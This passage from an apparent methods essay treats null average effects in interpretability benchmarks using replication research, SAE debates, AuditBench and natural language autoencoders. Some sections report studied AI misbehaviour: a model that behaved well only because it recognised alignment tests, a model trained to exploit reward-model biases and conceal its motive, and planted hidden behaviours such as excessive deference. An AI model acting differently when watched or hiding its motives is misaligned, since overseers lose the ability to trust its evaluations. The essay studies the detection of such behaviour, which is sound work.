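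Olsson-Collentine and colleagues give one reason why variation might grow with the average effect. Suppose a treatment shifts people's attitudes by 0.8 standard deviations, and the questionnaires at different sites pick up between 60% and 90% of the shift. The measured effects will range from 0.48 to 0.72. If the treatment does nothing, the measured effect will be zero at every site, however good the questionnaire is. The researchers add that a null average does not by itself rule out moderators.

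These results should make us think it less likely that a hidden moderator explains a failed replication. Thirteen effects in *Many Labs 2* did not replicate, and one of them, with an average near zero, varied significantly. That is about what we would expect if none of the 13 really varied, since chance would give about 0.65 significant Q tests. But 13 is a small number, and a true rate of nearly a third would still be compatible with seeing only one. A defender of a failed effect can reasonably ask for a test of a particular moderator, but should not expect others to assume that one exists.

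Critics have objected to broader readings of *Many Labs 2*. Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, argue that the variation in the project's results does have implications for failed replications and for statistical power. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* accepts that the project counts against the idea that a study might fail in Topeka because the original was run in Toledo, but objects to its claims about culture, which came from exploratory analyses. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* found that the project had little power to detect cultural differences, although reanalysis with other measures of culture did not substantially change the conclusions.

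Comparing sites cannot reveal a moderator that all the sites share. If an advertisement from the 1960s no longer affects anyone, it will fail at every site, and comparing the sites will not show that its age is the reason. Likewise, when every task in an interpretability benchmark uses the same SAE, layer and target model, the results may all be null because of that SAE, but comparing tasks could not show this.

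### Why benchmark tasks should vary more

The sites in a replication project repeat one protocol, whereas benchmark designers deliberately choose different tasks. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, distinguishes observable heterogeneity, where results differ between studies that look different, from unobservable heterogeneity, where results differ between studies that look identical. It found no support for unobservable heterogeneity in the Many Labs data. Most variation between benchmark tasks would be observable heterogeneity, which those data hardly address.

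In *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective*, Linden and Hönekopp (2020) compared 57 sets of close replications with 150 ordinary meta-analyses from cognitive, social and organisational psychology, whose studies address the same question with different materials and designs. Heterogeneity was moderate in the close replications and very high in the meta-analyses. One of their illustrations has a mean effect of 0.45 and a τ of 0.33, so 95% of true effects lie between −0.20 and 1.10. They also found that moderators explained little of the variation.

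*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) divides variation into three kinds. The last column of the table gives rough equivalents for interpretability.

| Kind of variation | In social science | In an interpretability benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Other participants, same protocol | Other test items of the same kind |
| Design | Another experiment on the same hypothesis | Another task, prompt format or way of training the target model |
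| Analysis | Other reasonable analyses of the same data | Another way of pooling tokens, choosing features or scoring |

Population variation, estimated from 70 multi-laboratory replications, tended to be small. Variation was large across designs, estimated from 11 projects that each tested one hypothesis with several experiments, and across analyses, estimated from five projects that each gave one dataset to many analysts. These last two estimates are uncertain because so few projects exist, but they suggest that the low heterogeneity in *Many Labs 2* is a poor guide to how much a method's effect will change between tasks. *Under my umbrella* similarly notes of the Many Labs data that direct replications should show less heterogeneity than studies that vary, for example, the strength of the treatment.

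There is another reason not to borrow psychology's prior. In a typical experiment, an effect of zero means that the treatment did nothing, which leaves little to moderate. In a benchmark, it usually means that two working methods did equally well. Suppose a method and its baseline both score 20 points above chance on average, that each varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7. The mean effect is zero, but its standard deviation between tasks is

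√(8² + 8² − 2 × 0.7 × 8 × 8) = 6.2 points.

The 60 science tasks and Petri's results on AuditBench, discussed earlier, both fit this expectation.

The lesson from psychology applies better when a tool may do nothing. An auditing agent might not use the SAE features it receives, or a selection procedure might never select an SAE probe. The effect would then be zero on every task, for the same reason that an inert treatment has no effect at any site.

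So the starting assumption for most benchmarks should be that there is some variation. That does not make any particular explanation of the variation likely, and a proposed moderator still has to pass the tests described earlier.

### Nudging and publication bias

Research on nudges shows that a large average effect can shrink while researchers still disagree about variation in the effects. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as by making one option the default, without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 440 effects from over 200 studies and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Effects on food choices were up to two and a half times as large as those in other areas.

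Published averages like this one are often too high because of publication bias, which means that significant results are published more often than others. Suppose every study of a treatment has a true effect of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, and significant positive results are 4.7 times as likely to be published as the rest, the ratio Mathur and VanderWeele estimated for developmental psychology. The published studies will then average about 0.31, even if every study was conducted properly.

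*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kvarven and colleagues compared published meta-analyses on 15 psychology topics with preregistered replications, each run by many laboratories. The meta-analytic average was significantly higher than the replication result for 12 topics, and nearly three times as high overall. Three standard corrections for publication bias did little to close the gap, perhaps because each has to estimate the bias from the same small set of biased studies.

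Mertens and colleagues had reported that severe publication bias would reduce their average effect to 0.08. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over many models of the bias, and got 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. They still found evidence of heterogeneity in every area except finance, and wrote that some nudges might work even if the average nudge does not. In another 2022 reply, Szaszi and colleagues argued that researchers should not expect such different interventions to have large and consistent effects.

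We cannot easily tell how much of the remaining variation is useful, because a biased literature distorts τ as well as the mean, and a correction can go wrong for both. Collections of trials that were not selected by result provide better evidence. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, with about 23 million participants. The nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The two sets of nudges also differed in kind and scale, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication. The 1.4-point average effect is small, but it is better than we would expect from the corrected meta-analysis alone.

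The interpretability equivalent of the published nudging literature is a collection of papers that each introduce a method and show it working. An average over those papers would probably be too high, and luck would partly determine which tasks the methods seem to excel on. A benchmark that reports every task it ran avoids this bias, as a multi-site replication does. The null average over 113 datasets is therefore better evidence about SAE probes than a similar number of separately published demonstrations.

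### Growth mindset and moderators named in advance

Yeager and colleagues (2019) chose their moderators before seeing the results of their growth mindset intervention, which teaches students that people can develop their intellectual abilities. They tested a version lasting under an hour on about 12,500 ninth-grade students in a nationally representative sample of 65 American public high schools. They preregistered the analysis, and a separate research company collected the data.

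They predicted that the intervention would mainly help lower-achieving students, and that its effect would depend on the school's achievement level and peer norms. To measure the norms, they recorded how many difficult maths problems students in the control group chose to attempt. Lower-achieving students' grades rose by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.16. The gain was larger in schools where the norms favoured taking on challenges. Statisticians who did not know what the variables stood for ran a separate Bayesian analysis, which supported the main results.

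In *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argued that most interventions work in some contexts and not in others, that convenience samples hide this, and that researchers should sample contexts deliberately and measure likely moderators. On this view, many disappointing replications show that researchers do not yet know where an effect occurs. Tipton and Yeager had both worked on the national experiment, which is the best example of the approach they recommend.

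Critics doubt that there is much of an effect to moderate. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) combined 63 studies with 97,672 students and found an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which was no longer significant after they corrected for publication bias. They also found that authors with a financial interest in positive results published larger effects. Tipton and colleagues replied that this analysis had averaged away the differences the theory predicts. They reanalysed the same data with a model that allowed for variation within studies and found a significant benefit for the at-risk students the intervention was meant to help.

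The national experiment is much stronger evidence for a moderator than a pattern found afterwards would be, and the benefit for lower-achieving students is credible. The result on peer norms is weaker because it rests on 65 schools and the norms were not randomly assigned, so schools with supportive norms may differ in other ways that matter. The gain is also small even for the students it helps most. In a benchmark, an equally well-supported moderator might show only that a method gains one point on one task family and nothing elsewhere, which would rarely justify using it.

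The experiment also differs from many that find a null average because its main prediction was a positive average for a group named in advance. Someone who claims, for example, that a probe works on deceptive models could do the same by naming the family of models, predicting the size of the gain and sampling models from that family before running any tests.

### Forecasting the ManyBabies replications

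If researchers understand why an effect varies, they should be able to predict its size at a new site. Li and colleagues tested this on two projects by ManyBabies, a group of laboratories that repeats well-known studies of infants. They used published studies to predict the effect at each site, with a 95% interval. They made these predictions with and without moderators such as the infants' age, and with and without a correction for publication bias. The replication results already existed, but the first author had not seen them.

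ManyBabies 1 tested whether infants prefer the high-pitched, exaggerated speech that adults use with them, and its sites differed in the infants' age, language and method. ManyBabies 4 tested whether infants prefer a character who helps another over one who hinders it. All its laboratories used the same videos and procedure, and 49.3% of the infants chose the helper, which is a null average. Errors in the table are in standard deviations.

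| | ManyBabies 1 | ManyBabies 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates used | 51 | 138 |
| Replication estimates forecast | 104 | 33 |
| Average error, simple mean | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Average error, corrected for publication bias | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Average error, corrected and with moderators | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Estimates inside the 95% interval, corrected and with moderators | 95.2% | 87.9% |

Correcting for publication bias greatly improved forecasts of the ManyBabies 1 results, but adding moderators made the forecasts worse. An earlier synthesis had found that age and method predicted infants' preference for infant-directed speech in the replication but not in the published studies, so moderator effects estimated from the literature were a poor guide to the replication.

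The ManyBabies 4 results varied more than any of the models predicted, despite the shared protocol. Li and colleagues conclude that unmeasured moderators probably caused the extra variation. If so, ManyBabies 4 is an exception to the pattern in *Many Labs 2*, because its effect varied even though the average was close to zero.

The evidence for that exception is moderate. The 95% intervals from three of the four models missed 5 of the 33 estimates, when correct intervals would be expected to miss one or two. Five or more misses would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The best model's intervals missed four, and four or more misses would happen about 8% of the time. The intervals also assume normally distributed errors, which is only roughly right for yes-or-no choices by a small group of infants. Some of the extra variation may come from that assumption, and some of the misses may come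 from forecasts that were too high on average. The original ManyBabies 4 team had tested several moderators, including the infants' attention to the videos, and found no significant interaction.

Li and colleagues recommend that future projects deliberately vary a few moderators across sites. When a shared protocol holds every known moderator constant, the project estimates one effect precisely but cannot explain why sites differ. Benchmarks have an advantage here because their designers can set a moderator to any level, as Pando did with the quality of a model's explanations.

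### Structure in networks that learned nothing

Interpretability also has a multiple-testing problem that is closer to one in brain imaging than to those in social psychology. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with the usual software. Some parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis had run thousands of tests without correcting for their number.

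In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that many interpretability methods fail in a similar way. They cite studies in which probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and other methods found plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Correcting for multiple tests removes the simplest cases, but it does not help when a probe on a random network performs far better than guessing.

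Their remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and compare the results. If T is the score on the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Méloux and colleagues applied the test, with 100 copies each, to three probing tasks:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
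|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Much better at every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, by a large margin | Only middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first layer | Better by the final layers |

A probe can succeed on a random network because the input already contains the answer. Place names carry geographical clues, and the word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 in the third experiment. Passing them through random layers only lowered this to about 0.38. For sentiment, the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so the result does not show that BERT has learned nothing about it.

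The choice of comparison can therefore create variation between tasks. If researchers define a probe's effect as its gain over guessing, the effect will be larger where the text gives the answer away, and a moderator analysis might attribute that difference to the model. The SAE study's design largely avoids this problem by comparing two probes on the same activations, so that both have the same clues. But if an SAE probe does better on some dataset, a randomised copy of the model is still useful for checking whether the feature it relies on reflects anything the model learned.

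Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. In their smallest example, two internal units A and B each copy an input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so a method that looks for the smallest sufficient circuit could correctly report A in one run and B in the next. More data would not remove this ambiguity, but setting each unit by hand and watching the output would show that both affect it. If a benchmark accepted only A, the method would pass on some runs and fail on others, although it had worked equally well each time.

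Some researchers would rather judge methods by their practical usefulness. Méloux and colleagues agree with the aim but point out that a usefulness benchmark without a proper comparison can also produce "dead salmons", or spurious findings. AuditBench partly addresses this by comparing agents that have each tool with an agent that has none. A stricter version would also give the agent SAE features from an unrelated model, to test whether even irrelevant text helps it generate new questions.

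### Which reforms carry over

Psychologists responded to failed replications by changing how they plan and publish studies. One change was preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. An interpretability team could in principle do the same by fixing the baseline, task families, moderators and smallest useful effect in advance. But anyone can run a public benchmark in an afternoon, look at the results and then file a plan, so preregistration is convincing only if the tasks do not exist yet or someone else is withholding them. Newly trained model organisms are a good choice because nobody can have seen their results.

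The plan should also bind people testing someone else's method. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) show in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that flexible choices of design and analysis can produce a false null as easily as a false success. In steering, using one strength for every SAE feature can make good features look useless. Several large replication projects sent their plans to the original authors for comment before collecting data. Benchmark designers could do the same with a method's developers, who would then have to raise any objections to the settings before seeing the scores.

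Preregistration does not make the chosen design representative. Holzmeister and colleagues note that when an effect varies with design and analysis, findings can be misleading even if each study preregisters a single analysis. They favour multiverse replications, which run many reasonable analyses on new data. This approach suits interpretability unusually well because running another pooling rule or prompt template takes far fewer resources than recruiting another sample of people.

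Registered reports go further than preregistration because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. The blog Replication Index cites a study by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens in which the share of significant results was over 90% in ordinary articles and about 50% in registered reports. The format would make it easier to publish negative results on SAEs or steering. But it fits poorly with a field where a new model may replace the one under study before reviewers finish reviewing the plan, so it is probably most useful for questions that do not depend on one model, such as whether a standard metric measures what it should.

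Replication by many teams needs the most adaptation. If 20 laboratories rerun the same code on the same model and test items, they will all get nearly the same number. Social scientists call this computational reproducibility, and it would repeat any bug or weak baseline in the original. Independent teams add more when each writes its own implementation and tasks from a shared definition of the family. Differences between their results would then include variation from design and analysis, which a single team cannot easily see in its own work.

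Replication projects have also learned to plan for effects smaller than those first reported. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend 90% power to detect between half and two thirds of the original effect. If the original result was barely significant, this requires roughly six to ten times the original sample. A task family that just reached significance with five tasks would need 30 to 50 new ones, assuming they are as noisy as the first five. Few benchmarks have that many tasks in one family, so most promising exceptions to a null average will stay unconfirmed until someone builds more tasks.

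## Deciding what to conclude from a null average

Analysts usually have to draw a conclusion before anyone has built more tasks. The conclusion they can justify depends on the size of τ, how precisely they can estimate it from the benchmark, and whether a moderator explains the variation.

| Pattern | Conclusion | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean near zero, τ small and well estimated | The method has no useful effect on tasks like these | Adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary probes |
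| τ large, moderator confirmed | The method helps on a named task family, and the claim should stop there | Relevance patching in Pando, when models explain themselves falsely |
| τ large, no confirmed moderator | The method helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and nobody can yet say which | Showing GPT-5.2 ten examples before a scientific calculation |
| τ poorly estimated | There are too few tasks to say | White-box tools in the four AuditBench configurations |

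The result for adding SAE probes probably belongs in the first row because the effect was exactly zero on 99 of the 113 datasets. The Pando average is somewhat above zero, but its moderator has the best support of any discussed so far.

Whether τ counts as small depends on Δ, the smallest effect that would matter. If the true effects are normal with a mean of zero, the share of tasks on which the method gains more than Δ is 1 − Φ(Δ/τ). With a Δ of 3 points, that share is 2% if τ is 1.5, 16% if τ is 3 and 38% if τ is 10. A reasonable rule is that the first row applies when the mean passes an equivalence test and the upper end of the 95% interval for τ is at most half of Δ.

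Few benchmarks will meet that rule. Even with no sampling error, the true τ could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times an estimate from ten tasks. An estimated τ of zero from four noisy tasks therefore belongs in the last row, even though it seems to fit the first.

### What a choice of tool is worth

Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. On that view, the implications of a null average can depend on who is using the tools. Someone who must use one tool for every task needs only the mean, and should choose the tool that uses fewer resources if the mean is zero. Variation between tasks may still help someone who can choose a tool for each one.

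Suppose the true effect θ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. A user with perfect foresight picks the method when θ is positive and the baseline otherwise, so the gain on each task is θ or zero. The average gain is

E[max(θ, 0)] = τ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40τ.

Real users have at best a moderator that predicts part of the effect. Write θ = m + u, where m is the predicted part, with variance R²τ², and u is the unpredictable rest. The user picks the method when m is positive. Over the chosen tasks u averages zero, so the gain is the average of max(m, 0), which is

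0.40 × τ × √R².

With a τ of 10 points, a user with perfect foresight gains 4 points per task on average. A moderator that explains a quarter of the variance (R² = 0.25) gives half that gain, 2 points, because the gain is proportional to the square root of R².

The R² has to hold on new tasks. In the study by Ma and colleagues, randomly shuffled framework labels explained 33% of the variation on average. When τ is 10, the formula would give a value of 2.3 points for such labels, although they would have no value in use.

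If using the method costs as much as c points of performance, the user should pick it only when m is above c. Writing s for τ√R², the gain after costs is

s φ(c/s) − c (1 − Φ(c/s)).

In the same example, s is 5. If using the method carries a penalty of 3 points, the gain falls from 2 points to 0.8, and the user picks the method on only 27% of tasks. A method with no penalty but a mean effect of −3 points gives the same result.

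The figure of 0.40 depends on the effects being normally distributed. If half of the tasks gain 10 points and half lose 10, as in the split benchmark, perfect foresight is worth 0.50τ. If nine tasks in ten show no effect and the rest divide evenly between large gains and equally large losses, perfect foresight is worth only 0.16τ.

A user with labelled data can also try both tools on the task first. The trial result then serves as the moderator, and τ²/(τ² + SE²) replaces R², where SE is the standard error of that result. The expected gain from the trial is 3.6 points with a τ of 10 and a standard error of 5, but only about 0.2 with a τ of 1 and a standard error of 2. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose between probes in this way, which is one reason to think that a small τ leaves little to gain from having SAE probes available.

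Auditors cannot run such a trial because they do not know what the model is hiding. To choose a tool, they need a moderator they can observe before the audit. A developer knows how it trained its own model, so a confirmed difference between training methods would be useful. Petri's effect in AuditBench depends heavily on the hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users who are wrong, but auditors do not know that behaviour in advance, so it cannot help them choose a tool. Knowing how the effect varies with the behaviour may still help researchers design better tools.

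### Safety claims and the hardest targets

Someone who wants assurance that a model hides nothing dangerous has to worry most about the models on which a tool fails. Suppose tool A finds the hidden behaviour in 50% of runs on every model, while tool B finds it in 95% of runs on half of the models and 5% on the other half. Both average 50%. Suppose also that an auditor runs each tool five times per model and checks every lead, so one success is enough. If the runs are independent, tool A finds the behaviour in 97% of models. Tool B finds it in nearly all of the first half but only 23% of the second, or about 61% overall.

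Auditing also changes the mix of problematic models that remain. Suppose half of all problematic models are easy to catch, and an audit catches them 90% of the time, while the other half are hard to catch, and it catches them 20% of the time. The first audit catches 55% of all problematic models. If developers fix those, 89% of the remaining problematic models are hard to catch, and a second audit of the same kind would catch only about 28% of the remaining models.

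AuditBench has such a gap. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate is 51.3% on the easiest group, document models with SFT, and 22.2% on the hardest, transcript models with KTO. A safety claim based on the first figure could be badly wrong for a model that resembles the second group. The benchmark's design should define the hard group, as it does here, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance.

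A tool with a null or negative average can still be worth adding if it finds behaviours that other tools miss. Petri's effects were largest on two behaviours, excessive deference and the animal-welfare behaviour. If runs are independent, two runs of the default agent would find excessive deference 46% of the time and the animal-welfare behaviour almost always. Replacing one of those runs with a Petri run raises the rate for excessive deference to 74% and lowers the rate for the animal-welfare behaviour only to 97%. Two Petri runs would do about as well on this pair, but Petri has a lower success rate than the default agent over all 14 behaviours. A clearer example is the behaviour of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, no white-box tool helped the agent find it, but scaffolded user sampling revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and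 14 of 16 on another.

Running separate audits and combining their findings may work better than giving one agent every tool. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as the default agent, and half of those agents used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Combining audits also adds false alarms. If each of five tools independently flags a harmless model 5% of the time, at least one will do so 23% of the time, so the extra tools help only if someone can check the leads.

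None of these calculations accounts for the difference between benchmark models and the systems that auditors will examine. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training like theirs alters a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training. A prediction interval from AuditBench applies to new models made in the same way, not to a frontier model with an unplanned flaw. White-box tools probably benefit most from these readable traces. If so, their gains on benchmark models may shrink on other models, and a null result on benchmark models is more discouraging than one on ordinary models would be.

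### The dispute over funding SAE research

Funders choose between lines of research, so they also have to guess how much a method could improve. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. In their own experiment, they trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The training data contained harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and the test data came from different datasets with new jailbreaks. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to do better on the new data because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

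Instead, linear probes on ordinary activations were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. SAEs did help the team spot formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, though the team thought it could plausibly have found these without SAEs.

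A single task provides no estimate of τ, but Smith and colleagues had reasons besides this result for changing their research direction. They also cited negative results on other kinds of probing, on steering and on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat baselines.

This argument is good against large claims for SAEs but weak against modest ones. If SAEs won on half of the tasks researchers thought promising, four independent attempts would all fail 6% of the time. If they won on a fifth, all four would fail 41% of the time. The attempts were also not independent, since at least three used SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The evidence therefore fits the team's position that SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field has probably invested too much in them,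 but that they remain useful for some purposes.

The same team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately a sparse set of features could reconstruct activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they say they now think they would have learned faster from proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. They recommend trying simple methods first. They describe SAEs as powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but think a purpose-built dataset is more useful when researchers already know what they want to study.

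The post's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to suppress that recognition, misbehaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The post also warns that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss a strategic liar.

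Researchers who still see value in SAEs, or in detailed understanding more generally, have responded in several ways. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that the moderator is whether the user already knows the concept. They argue that SAEs underperform when the user does, as in probing, steering and unlearning, and do well when the task is to discover unknown concepts. Their examples of discovery are finding what makes a news headline attract clicks and what a model represents while it writes a poem or adds numbers.

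A plausible reason for this difference is that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which puts a probe on it at a disadvantage, while logistic regression cannot list concepts that nobody has named. The moderator would also be useful for choosing a tool, because users know in advance whether they have a concept in mind. But Peng and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. With three failures and two successes, an irrelevant property shared by two of the five tasks has a one-in-ten chance of matching the successes exactly, and there are many properties to choose from. Success at discovery should also be compared with a baseline. In an online exchange with Sam Marks of Anthropic, one of the DeepMind authors said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other techniques, including ones that need no access to a model's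 internals.

Marks objected to judging SAEs by the probing result. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. In Marks's view, a loss to a simple baseline should usually lower expectations for interpretability as a whole. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides separate evidence of a problem with SAEs themselves. It tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features, and three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

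Marks also thinks the usual tasks miss most of what interpretability could offer. Marks estimates that only about 35% of its expected value comes from discovering unexpected problems. More would come from controlling part of a model's reasoning when no available data isolate that part. For example, researchers might stop a profession classifier from relying on gender without having any examples labelled by gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words works well in that example, and another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put enough effort into collecting data.

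In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao makes a longer-term case for understanding models in detail. Future systems may differ greatly from current ones, so methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, whereas a detailed understanding would be more likely to carry over. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons in models trained to be easier to interpret. A critic replied that humans cannot fully understand a large model, but still wanted some researchers to pursue this work.

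A null average on today's tasks is weak evidence against Gao's case, which concerns future models. That focus on future models also makes the case hard to test, so a funder should ask what intermediate result would count against it. Given the record of SAEs, moving some of their funding elsewhere seems reasonable, but ending all support would require more confidence that future versions will fail too. Anthropic has continued to work on them, and *Circuits Updates* (2026) included preliminary work on a new variant in June.

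### Natural language autoencoders

A benchmark of one method doesn't show how much other methods vary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a different way to read activations. Kantamneni had also led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy takes an activation h and writes a short text z describing it. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

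‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description therefore earns a better score when it contains more of the information needed to recover the original. Nothing in this formula requires readable text, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and penalise large departures from that starting point. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in activations.

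The auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

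Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the main numbers. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The gain depended on what else the agent could use:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
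|---|---|---|
| None | From under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

In the middle condition, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so it had little need for an NLA. With all the data available, it mostly searched the later training stages, where those documents were absent. Auditors know which data they have, so they could act on this moderator. NLAs mainly helped agents connect an odd behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

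A success rate of 12–15% is low for a single run but could be useful over several. If runs are independent and someone can confirm a correct answer, at least one of ten runs would succeed 72–80% of the time, compared with at most 26% without an NLA.

The evidence comes from one hidden motive in one model, so it can't be used to estimate τ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a layer where earlier work had located a relevant feature, and the output of NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. They extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, then fixed the rules after checking them against 22 reports graded by hand. NLA output sometimes includes false details, and NLAs take a lot of compute. The main training stage for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and each activation requires about 500 tokens of output.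 Anthropic calls the test a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. Running NLAs on AuditBench's 56 models, with scaffolded black-box tools as the baseline, would show how much the gain varies and whether tools that use less compute can match it.

The result also bears on the proposal by Peng and colleagues. Finding a hidden motive is a discovery task, and the SAE did not help, which counts modestly against the claim that SAEs suit discovery in general. But the researchers had trained this SAE only on generic data, and in earlier work agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents.

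A funder who had extrapolated from SAEs to every method of reading activations would have missed NLAs. Even a small change to one tool can make a large difference. The best tool in AuditBench uses an auxiliary model to write openings for the target to continue. Agents that had to write the openings themselves did only about as well as the default agent, and in two thirds of runs they never tried to write any.

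A funder who can compare methods and support the best one gains from variation between them, just as a user gains from choosing a tool for each task. Suppose the average effects of five new methods are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the five will have a true average effect of about +5.8 points. If each method's measured average also has a standard error of 5 points, the method that looks best will have a true average effect of only about +4.1 points, because the funder will sometimes pick the wrong one.

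## Reporting results so that others can reanalyse them

Readers can check a conclusion about a null average only if the paper reports more than the average. Several of the reanalyses discussed so far were possible because researchers had published results for individual tasks or counts of runs, while others stalled because researchers had not published them.

### What to publish

| Item | What readers can do with it |
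|---|---|
| Both scores, the effect and its standard error for every task | Recalculate the mean in other units or with other weights, and separate real variation from noise |
| Numbers of test items, seeds and runs | Work out a standard error that suits their own question |
| Forest plot | See clusters, outliers and tasks with no room for improvement |
| Mean with its 95% interval | Judge how large the average effect could be |
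| τ with its 95% interval | Tell small variation from variation the benchmark could not measure |
| Prediction interval | Judge what might happen on a new task |
| Task families, with the date when the researchers fixed them | Tell planned comparisons from later ones |
| Every moderator tried, including those dropped | Correct for the number of tests |
| Mean with each family left out | See whether one family decides the result |

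The run counts are easy to overlook, but without them we could not have compared different standard errors for AuditBench's four configurations.

The most useful supplement is a file with one row per test item and run, listing the method's score and the baseline's score. Readers can use it to calculate almost everything else in the table, including paired standard errors, which they cannot get from two separate averages.

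### A null result in one line and in full

Suppose a study compares SAE probes with logistic regression on 24 tasks. Each effect has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points.

| Task family | Effects on six tasks (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | +3, −2, +1, −3, +2, −1 | 0.0 |
| Social media posts | +8, +5, +2, +7, +3, +5 | +5.0 |
| Legal documents | −6, −1, −4, −7, −2, −4 | −4.0 |
| Computer code | −1, +4, +2, −2, +3, 0 | +1.0 |

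A typical paper would report this in one line:

> SAE probes did not significantly outperform logistic regression across 24 tasks (+0.5 points, p = 0.54).

A fuller version takes one paragraph:

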